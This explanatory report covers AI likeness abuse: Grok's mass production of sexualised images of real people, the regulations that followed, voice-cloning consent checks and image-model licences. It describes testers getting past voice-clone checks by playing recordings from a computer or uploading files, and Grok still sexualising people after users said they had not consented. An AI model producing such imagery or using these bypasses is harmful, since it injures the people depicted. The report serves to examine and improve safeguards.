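The block also didn't extend to Grok's own app or website, which still let users generate sexual content in private when Conger and colleagues published their article on 22 January. Keeping an image private spares the person shown from public abuse, but the user can still save it and send it to her employer. On X itself, Grok by then mostly didn't respond to requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, which apparently weren't classed as revealing.

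### How many images there were

The best-known estimate of Grok's sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse. CCDH used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, and 101 of those as likely to show children. Scaled up to all the images, that gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 likely to show children.

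The method is far less precise than those last digits imply. With a sample this large, chance should move the 65% by less than one percentage point either way, or about 30,000 images. The sorting tool is a larger source of error. CCDH gave it an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of its positive results that were correct with the share of true cases it found. If that score held for the whole sample, the true total could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 3.3 million, depending on whether the tool more often flagged images wrongly or missed true cases.

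The figure for children is less certain because it rests on 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a generated picture adds an error that nobody has measured. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That overstates the evidence because 23,000 is a central estimate and CCDH's definition is broader than those in many criminal laws.

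The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids, so an ordinary picture of a man in swimming trunks would count. CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so its total mixes edits of real photographs with pictures of people who don't exist, as Engadget points out. The total can't be used to tell how many images were non-consensual, although newspapers and politicians have often used it that way.

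Other researchers counted differently:

| Who counted | Images covered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000, 29 December to 8 January | Sexual situations, revealing clothing or sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Paul Bouchaud, AI Forensics | 20,000, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
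| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% |

Conger and colleagues made the most cautious estimate, 1.8 million sexual pictures of women over nine days. They used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Oh reported the highest share, but she looked at a single day.

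The definitions and dates differ too much to average these results. All four show that sexualised pictures were a large share of what Grok posted, and 1.8 million is a sensible minimum to quote. The number of real people Grok depicted matters more to the victims, but it can't be worked out from any of the four results, because a single woman may appear in hundreds of pictures.

Grok's output was far larger than that of other deepfake sites, but the comparison needs similar care because a bikini picture and a pornographic video aren't equally harmful. Oh found that Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, while the five other leading deepfake sites averaged 79. Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023.

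### Reports after the block

CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. It also found that some images remained accessible after the posts containing them were removed.

In June 2026, WIRED found explicit deepfakes of well-known women still on Grok's platform, months after xAI had promised to tighten moderation. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) adds that xAI then removed the links WIRED had found. This is good evidence of poor moderation but weaker evidence of what Grok would still generate in June, because some of the pictures may have been made before the January block.

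Reuters tested Grok's image generation and found that it still produced sexualised images of people even when users explicitly said that the subjects hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This is the more damning result because the usual excuse, that consent normally can't be verified from a request, doesn't apply when the user has said there was none. The October article doesn't date the test, so it doesn't prove that Grok still behaved this way in the autumn. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, disclosed further restrictions on Grok in October.

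These reports show that the safeguards still let some requests through after January, but none gives a failure rate. Grok might have gone from refusing almost no such requests to refusing half of them or nearly all of them.

Low staffing may be part of the explanation. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users, according to an outside estimate. She concludes that the company removed its guardrails or never built them, in pursuit of speed and "edginess". The staffing figure makes neglect plausible but doesn't show what the company's motive was.

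### The policy now in force

SpaceXSI's current policy, effective 14 August 2026, fills the gap that the bikini pictures exposed by prohibiting "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other edit that puts a real person in an intimate or sexual context. It also forbids running websites that sell prohibited Grok outputs. *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026) records that ConductAtlas first captured the undressing clause on 12 July, so the company had added it by then, presumably in response to the scandal.

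The clause on undressing covers edits. A picture of a famous actress generated from her name alone alters no photograph, so the case against it under that clause is weaker, though SpaceXSI might argue that the picture alters her "likeness". If that argument fails, only the old line on pornography and the general privacy rule remain. X's January filter drew a similar distinction.

It is also unclear whether the new clause applies to Grok on X, where the scandal took place. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, do not govern Grok on X, which falls under X's own terms. The acceptable use policy covers anyone using "our Service", a phrase it takes from SpaceXSI's terms. Unless X's terms incorporate that policy, the clause may not bind someone who uses Grok's X account to undress a stranger in an image, the conduct that prompted the clause.

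The terms also make users responsible for everything they put into Grok and everything it generates for them. Users must promise that they have the consents SpaceXSI needs to use any likeness they upload. Daniel hasn't signed this contract, so it can't stop him from suing the company, but SpaceXSI could try to recover its costs from the colleague who uploaded his photograph.

### Where the official cases stand

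Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026 but has not yet reached a provisional finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, explains that the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It set aside the duties to protect children from harmful but legal content after X fixed a fault, not directly related to Grok, that let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom plans another update before the end of the year and could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

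The investigation treats X as a site that hosts content, even though a sister product made the pictures. The law firm Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Act doesn't cover a standalone chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it doesn't search multiple websites and it can't generate pornography. An image generator that blocks pornography but allows bikini edits could therefore fall outside the Act if it had no search or sharing features.

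The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. It ordered X to preserve its internal documents on Grok on 8 January 2026, and Vergnolle was still awaiting an outcome on 3 December. The investigation is separate from the €120 million fine that X received in late 2025. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that in July the Commission accepted X's remedies for the breaches behind that fine.

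Vergnolle's study found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. That seems hard to dispute for Grok's X account, because users summoned Grok in X posts and it replied there. X would have a better argument that it didn't need to assess the standalone app.

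In June, Labour MP Jess Asato sued Grok's developer, xAI, in the High Court for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). Users had prompted Grok to make sexualised images of her after she publicly criticised Musk and the chatbot. Her claim also cites a video that she says showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. On 28 July, Reuters reported that she had also asked the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images of her. The court had not ruled on that request at the time.

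Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. If the court accepts this, a developer could be liable even if its contract makes the user responsible. Like an opt-out, the order would be difficult because xAI would need reference pictures of her face. Those are easy to find for an MP, but a filter that blocks sexual edits of anyone would protect Daniel better.

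Liability is less settled in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post, but Grok made these pictures and posted them from its own account. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Fortune that this was the first time "the platform itself" had generated non-consensual pornography at scale. She thought the laws on child sexual abuse material posed the biggest legal risk to the company.

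### What the new laws require

The new rules differ in whether they bind the company that makes a model or the site that carries its pictures:

| Measure | Whom it mainly binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, United States | People who share images, and host sites | No sharing without consent; removal within 48 hours of a valid request |
| Nudification ban, European Union | Developers, and organisations that use their systems | No purpose-built tools; reasonable safety measures in others |
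| Ofcom's code measures, United Kingdom | Host sites | Automatic detection of known images, or something equally effective |
| Offence of making or supplying tools, United Kingdom | Developers and suppliers | No AI tools for creating intimate images |

The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. According to RAINN, it makes sharing intimate images without consent a crime, including AI deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a verified request. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, so X did not yet have to meet the removal requirement when Grok was posting the images it generated.

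The Act's definition of an intimate image covers nudity, sexual acts and sexual fluids. It would cover the explicit picture of Daniel if someone posted it, but not the other two pictures or most bikini edits. The Act also doesn't require a developer to prevent anything. If the colleague generates the explicit picture and keeps it on his laptop, nobody has broken this law.

The European ban is part of a regulation that amends the AI Act. The regulation was published on 24 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), which summarised the deal in May, companies may not put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material,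 or market a system without "reasonable safety measures" against such content. Euronews (2026) reports that fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and that authorities can order a product off the market. Developers outside Europe have to comply if they offer their services to people there.

Purpose-built undressing apps are the easy case, since hardly anyone defends them. For Grok, ChatGPT or Gemini, the outcome depends on which safety measures count as "reasonable". The European Parliament's earlier negotiating position, set out in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have spared only systems with "effective" safety measures. "Reasonable" sounds more forgiving, since a company that tried hard but often failed might meet that standard without being "effective". A regulator could interpret the word more strictly by considering how often a product still produces intimate images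 in realistic tests. It would also have to decide whether a bikini edit counts as "intimate".

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it hadn't finished enforcing the Digital Services Act. Her frustration is understandable after eleven months without a decision. But that Act regulates platforms, and people could make pictures privately in Grok's app without posting them on one. The new ban covers those pictures because it applies to the system that generates them. It would be a better response to the scandal if it were enforced faster.

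Since 30 September, the British regulator Ofcom has expected platforms covered by its code to use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent, or to prove that their own methods work equally well. The software turns a known image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprint of each new upload. Ofcom (2026) recommends StopNCII, a database to which people can add fingerprints from their own devices without handing over the pictures. When an upload matches, the platform still has to judge whether the content is illegal.

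Hash matching works well against a real photograph that is repeatedly reposted, but less well against AI-generated images, because each new image has a new fingerprint. The person shown has to find a copy before adding it to the database, and by then its creator may have made more. Ofcom also intends to consult by the end of 2026 on code changes to reflect a law that requires removal within 48 hours of a report. That law has the same weakness, because someone must find and report an image before the deadline applies.

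Parliament has dealt with the tools separately. Ofcom's *Statement* (May 2026) describes a new offence of making or supplying AI tools "that can be used to create intimate images". Taken literally, that would cover nearly every capable image generator and the small add-on files that let a model reproduce one person's face. Ofcom elsewhere calls it a ban on "nudification tools", which suggests something much narrower. Under the narrower reading, the offence would cover an app sold for undressing people but probably not a general chatbot with weak filters, such as Grok in January.

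## Voices

One of Daniel's colleagues wants the farewell card to play a greeting in his voice. She could upload a voicemail he left her and have a service clone his voice from it. She could type a description, such as "a slow, slightly hoarse man in his forties", and adjust it until the result sounded like him. Or one of the service's ready-made voices might happen to sound like him.

The office would hear much the same greeting in each case, but the company could check different things. If the voice is made from a voicemail, the company can ask the speaker to record his consent. If it is made from a typed description, the company can check only the description and how the result sounds. The actor who recorded the ready-made voice presumably consented, so the dispute would be about whether Daniel has any claim over a voice that merely resembles his.

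Voice fakes are dangerous because people on the phone have little else by which to identify a caller. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee for the non-profit Consumer Reports, Brookman (2025) quotes someone with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence who was fooled by a call that sounded like a nephew. Brookman also describes a Maryland school's athletic director who reportedly cloned the principal's voice to make it seem that he had made racist remarks.

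### Sky and Scarlett Johansson

In May 2024 Scarlett Johansson publicly objected to "Sky", one of ChatGPT's voices, because she thought it strongly resembled her own. She said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Voice, Likeness, and Fair Use in the Age of AI* recounts that she had played an AI in the 2013 film *Her* and that Altman had posted the word "her" on social media. OpenAI paused Sky but maintained that the actor behind it wasn't meant to imitate Johansson.

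According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, the company began selecting the voices in May 2023, working with professional actors, talent agencies and casting directors. If so, the search started months before Altman's request, which makes it less likely that OpenAI looked for a substitute after Johansson refused. The timing doesn't show what kind of voice the casting directors wanted. Even if the resemblance was accidental, Altman's post encouraged people to notice it.

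A consent check couldn't have prevented this dispute, because the actor had agreed to record her own voice. Giving Johansson a veto over every voice like hers would also be unfair to that actor, who may naturally talk that way. American courts have instead focused on deliberate imitation, as in Bette Midler's case against Ford and a similar one Tom Waits won against Frito-Lay. The Disruptive Competition Project notes that these cases mainly protect well-known people, so they would give Daniel little protection.

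A rule for stock voices therefore has to cover how the company chooses and promotes them. A company that casts for "someone like Johansson" is imitating her even if the actor it hires consents, and hinting at Johansson in an advertisement exploits the resemblance even if the company didn't seek it when casting. A developer could keep its casting notes and ask outside listeners, before launch, whether a voice reminds them of anyone. That seems much easier than withdrawing a voice that millions of people have heard.

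Users can also prompt a stock voice to sound more like someone else. OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide offers developers 13 built-in voices and lists "impressions" among the qualities a prompt can control. When a developer tells a built-in voice to impersonate Johansson, the likeness is deliberate, and OpenAI's ban on impersonation applies if the aim is to deceive. When OpenAI released earlier speech models in March 2025, Learn Prompting reported that the company monitored them to ensure they kept to the preset voices. Such monitoring could catch an unwanted imitation, but it might also block a harmless comic accent.

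### Voices made from a description

OpenAI's guide to custom voices suggests that Prompt-to-Voice customers describe qualities such as accent, apparent age, pitch, hoarseness and pace. They don't need a recording of anyone, and an organisation can save up to 100 of these voices. The guide tells customers not to ask for a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, and it doesn't allow children's voices.

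Avoiding names prevents the easiest misuse, but someone who wants Johansson's voice can still try to describe it. The service terms forbid this, at least on paper, because their section on Prompt-to-Voice bans reproducing a voice without express consent, whether or not the customer types a name. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms* dates that section to October 2026. An accidental resemblance probably doesn't count, because "reproduce" suggests copying. Customers who follow the guide keep the original description, which could be useful evidence in a dispute. Three lines about a particular actress's laugh would look much more suspicious than "a calm voice for a support line."

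The same section excludes Prompt-to-Voice from OpenAI's indemnity, its promise to protect business customers against certain legal claims. Suppose a hotel chain generates a voice for its booking line and an actress sues because it sounds like her. The hotel chain would have to pay for its own defence and any damages. Under OpenAI's ordinary API terms, the indemnity covers only claims that an output infringes intellectual property, and it has several exceptions. It's unclear how much protection the exclusion removes, because a claim over someone's voice might not have been covered anyway.

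The exclusion still leaves the hotel with the risk of an accidental resemblance, which it can do little about because the manager may never have heard of the actress. OpenAI could compare each new voice with recordings of well-known speakers, though it would need to have those recordings. OpenAI has a better case for excluding deliberate imitation, since it can't control a customer who describes a famous singer and then uses the voice in a car advertisement. A fairer clause would cover customers who described an ordinary voice and followed the rules.

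### How the companies check a speaker

ElevenLabs sells two kinds of voice clone with very different checks. Its Instant Voice Clone generates speech from a short reference recording without retraining the model. Fora Soft (2026), a software firm's buying guide updated in November, reports that users only have to confirm that they have the right to clone the voice. The plan that includes Instant Voice Clone costs $6 a month.

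ElevenLabs' Professional Voice Clone retrains the model on about 30 minutes or more of recordings and requires a $22 plan. According to ElevenLabs' *Create a perfect digital copy of your voice*, the company verifies the voice by giving the user ten seconds to read a displayed text aloud and comparing the reading with the uploaded recordings. Users can't make a professional clone of anyone else, even with that person's consent, according to the company's *Voice Cloning* help page. Fora Soft explains that a narrator who wants a publisher to use her voice must create the clone on her own account and share it. This is good for the narrator because the clone stays in her account.

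The stricter check therefore applies to the better clone, which makes sense for audiobooks but less sense for fraud. A scammer posing as a relative who has crashed the car needs to sound right for only 30 seconds on a bad line, and an instant clone may be good enough for that. According to ElevenLabs' *Are there any restrictions on what voices I can upload*, the company can trace any audio back to the user who generated it, but the victim of a scam call usually has no recording to send.

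ElevenLabs protects famous people's voices better than Daniel's. Brookman reports that a political consultant and a magician used the company's software for a 2024 robocall in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections*, also from 2024, described "No-Go" technology that blocked the voices of hundreds of candidates, officials and celebrities. The company still lists blocking celebrity and other high-risk voices among its safeguards. Daniel's voice isn't among those blocked, but under ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), dated 9 October, he can report an unauthorised use of it. Even a failed attempt to break the policy counts as a violation.

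OpenAI is more restrictive about cloning voices from recordings. Only eligible customers can do it, and they must first contact its sales team. The speaker has to read a fixed sentence beginning "I am the owner of this voice and I consent". The system rejects any departure from the script and any sample from a different speaker. Because the sentence never changes, anyone who obtained a recording of the speaker reading it could presumably submit that recording again.

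OpenAI's sentence also names OpenAI but not the customer who will use the voice. Under Microsoft's instructions for its personal voice feature, the speaker gives their own name and the customer's, and says that they are "aware that recordings of my voice will be used by" that company. The developer must also enter both names, and Microsoft doesn't let anyone change them later. An actor who later hears her voice advertising another firm's loans can point to the company she named. Being aware of something isn't the same as agreeing to it, so OpenAI's wording is better on that point. Neither script limits what the voice may say, which was also the gap in Sora's cameos.

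| Product | What the voice is made from | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Instant Voice Clone | A short recording | The user's confirmation of the right to clone it |
| ElevenLabs Professional Voice Clone | About 30 minutes or more of recordings | The speaker reads a displayed text, and software matches the voice |
| OpenAI custom voice | A recording of up to 60 seconds | The speaker reads a fixed consent sentence, and software matches the voice |
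| OpenAI Prompt-to-Voice | A typed description | No recording; express consent to reproduce anyone's voice |
| Microsoft personal voice | A recording | The speaker reads a statement naming themselves and the company |

### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025, Consumer Reports published the best-known comparison of voice-cloning safeguards. It chose six companies that offered free or cheap tools and differed in how they guarded against misuse. Researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from publicly available audio. They also checked what information each company collected from its customers.

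The researchers easily made the clone with products from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which required only a ticked box or a similar statement. Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak. NBC Miami reported that the researchers got past Resemble AI's check by playing a recording from a computer, and that only Descript's check was somewhat effective. Descript required a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake without another cloning service, but a person could use one of the services that require only a ticked box to fake it.

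Four of the six failed, or five if a check that can be defeated with a loudspeaker doesn't count. Descript did best on consent but, like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, required only a name or email address to open an account.

Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists the study's limits, including its small sample and its reliance on information from the companies, some of which didn't reply. Consumer Reports also picked the six companies to show a range of practices, so the results don't give a failure rate for the whole industry. The test showed how little protection someone like Daniel had, but because it used an employee's voice, it couldn't show how well ElevenLabs blocked the cloning of celebrities' voices.

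In Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, the organisation urged companies to add a technical check of the speaker's consent. Brookman's testimony lists further recommendations:

- collecting credit card details, so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio;
- blocking clones of politicians and celebrities;
- refusing to generate phrases that scammers commonly use;
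- offering a tool that detects the company's own audio.

ElevenLabs already had a version of some of these, but in November 2026 its instant clone still relied on the user's word.

### Speechify, before and after September 2026

A later test, described in the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), focused on Speechify. Law students at UCLA prepared the complaint, which is dated 27 July and addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. By the time of the test, Speechify's website displayed a script for the speaker to read, but it accepted a recording of something else that the testers played. They could also skip the script by uploading a file.

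Testers used Speechify to clone the voices of a private person and a public figure, Joe Biden, and had the Biden clone repeat the New Hampshire robocall. The service also read out scam scripts, including one in which a grandchild under arrest needs $5,000 for bail. The draft accuses Speechify of making users promise not to clone celebrities while promoting a "Barack Obama voice simulator" on its own blog.

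The complaint is one side's case against a company, and it doesn't include the number of attempts the testers made. But one mismatched recording is enough to show that the website wasn't reliably comparing the speaker's words with the script. A script that isn't reliably checked may be worse than a ticked box, because people could reasonably believe it protects them.

Speechify changed the rules for its API on 23 September. Until then, developers had only to supply the speaker's name and email address. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the replacement:

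1. The developer requests a phrase when the speaker is ready to record. It works only once and soon expires.
2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud.
3. Speechify transcribes the recording and checks the words.
4. It also checks that the speaker is the person whose voice the developer wants to clone.

Asking speakers to confirm consent by reading a new phrase each time is better than using OpenAI's fixed sentence, because an old recording of the speaker won't contain the right words. It won't necessarily stop someone who already has a clone of the speaker's voice from another service and uses it to read the phrase.

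Speechify gave developers less than its usual 12 months to switch because it considered unchecked cloning "a safety liability". The shorter deadline is welcome, although Consumer Reports had pointed out the problem 18 months earlier. Earlier clones still work. The students tested the website, but the change concerns the API, so it doesn't show whether the website now checks what people read.

### Why image tools rarely ask for a recording

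Voice companies can ask for recorded proof of consent partly because they need a recording anyway. In *Voice Cloning with Consent*, a demonstration by the AI model host Hugging Face, the model can learn a speaker's voice from the same recording in which the speaker agrees to the cloning. The speaker's words express consent in a voice that identifies them. A photograph identifies a person but can't show that they agreed to anything, so an image tool would need a separate live check.

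People often edit pictures of each other, usually for harmless reasons such as brightening a face or removing a stranger from the background. Few would get recorded consent from everyone shown before making such edits. There are fewer innocent reasons to clone someone's voice without telling them, though a podcast producer might do it to correct one mispronounced word.

The best reason for the difference is that a voice clone is reusable. After one check, a user can generate thousands of sentences that the speaker has never seen, while an edit of Daniel's photograph produces one picture. The check therefore takes little effort per use, and a mistake in it does more damage. This also applies to image tools that save a reusable likeness, such as Google's avatars, and is a good reason for their recorded check.

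The difference is harder to justify for realistic video. If a tool can turn one photograph of Daniel into a clip of him resigning, strangers may believe it even if the voice is wrong. Recorded consent would be reasonable there, with lighter checks for cartoons and small edits. By the same reasoning, ElevenLabs should require a recording from the speaker for instant clones, which are also reusable, and it already has the technology to do so. This would mainly burden people who have a right to the voice but can't get the speaker to make a recording.

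### People who have lost their voice

Someone with motor neurone disease (ALS) may have hours of old home videos and a better claim to the voice in them than anyone else. But they may no longer be able to read a text aloud within ten seconds, or their voice may no longer match the videos. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* advises users who fail the check to speak in a similar style to their uploaded audio, which this patient may be unable to do. OpenAI's guide gives no alternative to the spoken sentence.

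ElevenLabs has a separate programme for such people. Plushcap, which summarises company blogs, reports that it aims to provide a million voices to people with permanent speech loss from conditions such as ALS and cerebral palsy, and that patients and clinicians can apply directly. This is better than letting everybody rely on a ticked box. A patient who can't speak can still consent by typing or with an eye tracker, and a clinician can confirm who they are. Patients diagnosed early enough could record the consent sentence along with their voice samples.

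Some people with cerebral palsy have never had speech clear enough to copy. A sibling could read the consent script and provide a voice to copy, or the person could design one from a description using Prompt-to-Voice. OpenAI warns that this tool doesn't guarantee a unique voice, which matters more to someone who will use the voice to talk to their children than to a hotel.

Blocks on cloning public figures' voices also need an exception for the figures themselves. If a government minister lost her speech, a filter that recognised her old recordings might stop her from cloning her voice. Fora Soft reports that ElevenLabs prohibits impersonating officials even when the user claims to have authorisation. A minister using her own voice isn't impersonating anyone, but an automatic block can't verify that she is the one asking, so a member of staff would have to approve her request.

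## Business customers, downloadable models and hosting sites

Filters, account bans and consent checks work best when the developer runs the model and deals with the user directly. But many people use image models through another company's app, and others download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer.

Black Forest Labs offers its FLUX image models to business customers, as downloads and through hosting sites. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), last revised on 4 August, prohibits realistic sexual or intimate depictions of real people without their "verified, documented, and informed consent". The rule covers every FLUX model, but the company's ability to enforce it varies greatly depending on how the model is provided.

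### One portrait by app, API and download

Black Forest Labs' *Website and FLUX Terms of Service*, which apply on the company's own site, require users to guarantee that any identifiable person in an output has consented. This covers pictures generated from a typed description as well as edited photographs, so it is broader than section 6 of OpenAI's service terms. A user may ignore the guarantee, but the company runs the model on its own site and may ban users it catches breaking the rules. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) also describes filters for sexual content on the company's hosted services.

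Black Forest Labs' *FLUX API Service Terms* (2026), which apply outside the EU, require business customers, such as the maker of a greeting-card app, to screen what their users submit and to give them rules at least as strict as the usage policy. Inside the EU, its *EU Developer Terms of Service* (2026) require customers to cut off any user they know is breaking the rules. The EU terms also forbid uploading pictures of anyone under 18, or of adults without their consent. A card company in Berlin therefore breaches its contract if it lets a grandmother upload a photo of her grandson who is under 18.

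API requests run on servers that Black Forest Labs controls, so its filters can still block the portrait. But Black Forest Labs may know only which customer sent the request, in which case it depends on the card company to find the person responsible. It could suspend the card company, but a developer would hesitate to cut off every other user of the app over one picture. The EU terms require the card company's user agreement to be "no less protective of us", which refers to Black Forest Labs and does not cover Daniel.

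If the colleague downloads a model, very little of this remains. The download page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* requires him to share his contact details and click to accept the licence. The *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* prohibits non-consensual intimate images and violations of "digital replica" rights. It also requires him either to use a content filter or to review outputs himself for unlawful content before passing them on.

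Making the portrait automatically ends his licence, and he must then stop using the model. But nobody is likely to find out, and the file will still work. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it can't fully withdraw a model once people have copies. It sends takedown requests to websites and services that misuse its models, which may work against a public undressing site but not against someone using the model privately on his own laptop.

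Black Forest Labs can see slightly more about businesses that pay to run FLUX on their own servers. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require them to report usage, such as the number of images, and to delete the model when the licence ends. An image count doesn't show whether Daniel appears in any of the images.

The two smallest FLUX.2 models come with even fewer conditions, because Black Forest Labs released them under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. By its own terms, the company's usage policy covers these models too, but someone who received one under Apache could reasonably reply that the licence contains no such condition. The company expects people to run its small models at home most often, so some of the models best suited to private use have the weakest contractual restrictions. It defends this by pointing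 out that the small models produced the fewest prohibited images in its tests. That is a decent defence, because Daniel is better protected by a model that can't easily draw the portrait than by a clause he can't enforce.

### Likeness clauses in open-weight licences

The licences differ more over non-sexual pictures. Suppose the colleague makes a realistic picture of Daniel lying drunk under his desk. Black Forest Labs prohibits it without his verified consent, because its clause also covers "degrading" and "misleading" depictions. That requirement is unusually demanding, but the policy doesn't explain who has to verify the consent. Another of its clauses bans false representations "likely to deceive a reasonable viewer" unless the user makes an appropriate disclosure. OpenAI's "confuse authenticity" clause has no reasonable-viewer standard.

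Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 July 2025, explicitly covers people who run the company's Stable Diffusion image models themselves. It prohibits impersonation without consent or legal right, "including defamatory content", so the drunk picture probably violates it only if the colleague presents it as real. The nude portrait violates the policy much more clearly, because the policy bans both non-consensual intimate imagery and sexually explicit content in general.

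The licence for Tencent's open-weight image model HunyuanImage 3.0 also prohibits impersonation without consent, authorisation or legal right (Tencent, 2025). The drunk picture would more likely break its rule against intentionally disparaging people. If the colleague posts the picture publicly, he must also identify it "expressly and conspicuously" as machine-generated. The policy has no clause on intimate imagery, so the nude portrait breaks only its general rules on harm and unlawful use.

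Tencent's licence doesn't apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea, so any use of the model there is unlicensed. This may reduce Tencent's legal exposure, but it does little to protect a person living in London, because someone who ignores the territorial limit is unlikely to obey the rule on impersonation.

Alibaba, another Chinese developer, places even fewer conditions on its video model Wan 2.2, which the European Open Source AI Index lists under Apache 2.0. According to Morphic's *Wan 3.0*, Alibaba offers Wan 3.0 only through an API and has released no open version since 2.2. Alibaba can therefore filter requests to its latest model, but not to downloaded copies of Wan 2.2.

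A licence can still restrain a business that has something to lose, even if a private user with the same model files could break it unnoticed. In July 2025, a new Stability AI policy banned sexually explicit content. Civitai, a site where people share image models and run them online, responded by removing Stability's core models from its image generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

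### What the hosts prohibited

Hosting sites can remove a model to prevent further downloads from their sites, even when its developer can no longer control the copies already downloaded. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) compared the rules of Civitai and Hugging Face as they stood before Civitai changed its policy in May 2025.

Hugging Face prohibited content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented". Read literally, this rule is stricter than any of the developers' licences, since it covers even a flattering portrait. Civitai stated that "everyone has the right to their own likeness" and prohibited mature or suggestive depictions of real people, but its rule applied to what visitors saw on the site. It didn't clearly forbid a model of an actress uploaded with non-suggestive sample pictures, even if the model's description hinted at sexual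 uses.

| Company | Text | Rule on likeness | Rule on intimate imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Usage policy, 4 August 2026 | No abusive or misleading realistic depictions without verified consent | Prohibited without verified consent |
| Stability AI | Acceptable use policy, 31 July 2025 | No impersonation without consent or legal right | Prohibited, with all sexually explicit content |
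| Tencent | HunyuanImage 3.0 licence, September 2025 | No impersonation without consent, authorisation or legal right | No specific clause |
| Hugging Face | Content policy, as quoted in 2025 | No content without the explicit consent of those shown | Prohibited without explicit consent |
| Civitai | Rules since May 2025 | No models made to recreate real people | Prohibited for real people |

### Two counts of models made to depict real people

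Most of these models are adapters, add-on files that teach a larger model a particular style or face. The most common type is the LoRA. An adapter removes much of the protection that private people have when the original model hasn't learned their faces. Hawkins and colleagues point out that creators need only a small set of photographs and consumer equipment, so Daniel's social media account might hold enough photographs.

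The researchers collected the records of all 34,439 Civitai models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". These models were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 downloads per model. Of the hundred most downloaded, 97 depicted identifiable women, one depicted an identifiable man, and two depicted mixed groups. Not everyone depicted was famous; one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Creators received only about $1,500 in tips in total, so tips can't have been much of a motive.

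The study's best-known figure, that 96% of the models depicted women, comes from a separate part of the research. The team took 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from both sites, judged by hand which ones were meant to depict real people, and found about 2,080. None of the model descriptions they examined on Hugging Face mentioned consent. Among Flux adapters on Civitai, the share made to depict real people reached 44% in December 2024, four months after Flux came out.

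Only 197 of those 2,080 models were on Hugging Face. Its stricter rule may have helped keep the number down, but Civitai was built for sharing image models and attracted people who wanted them, so the difference isn't good evidence that the rule's wording had an effect.

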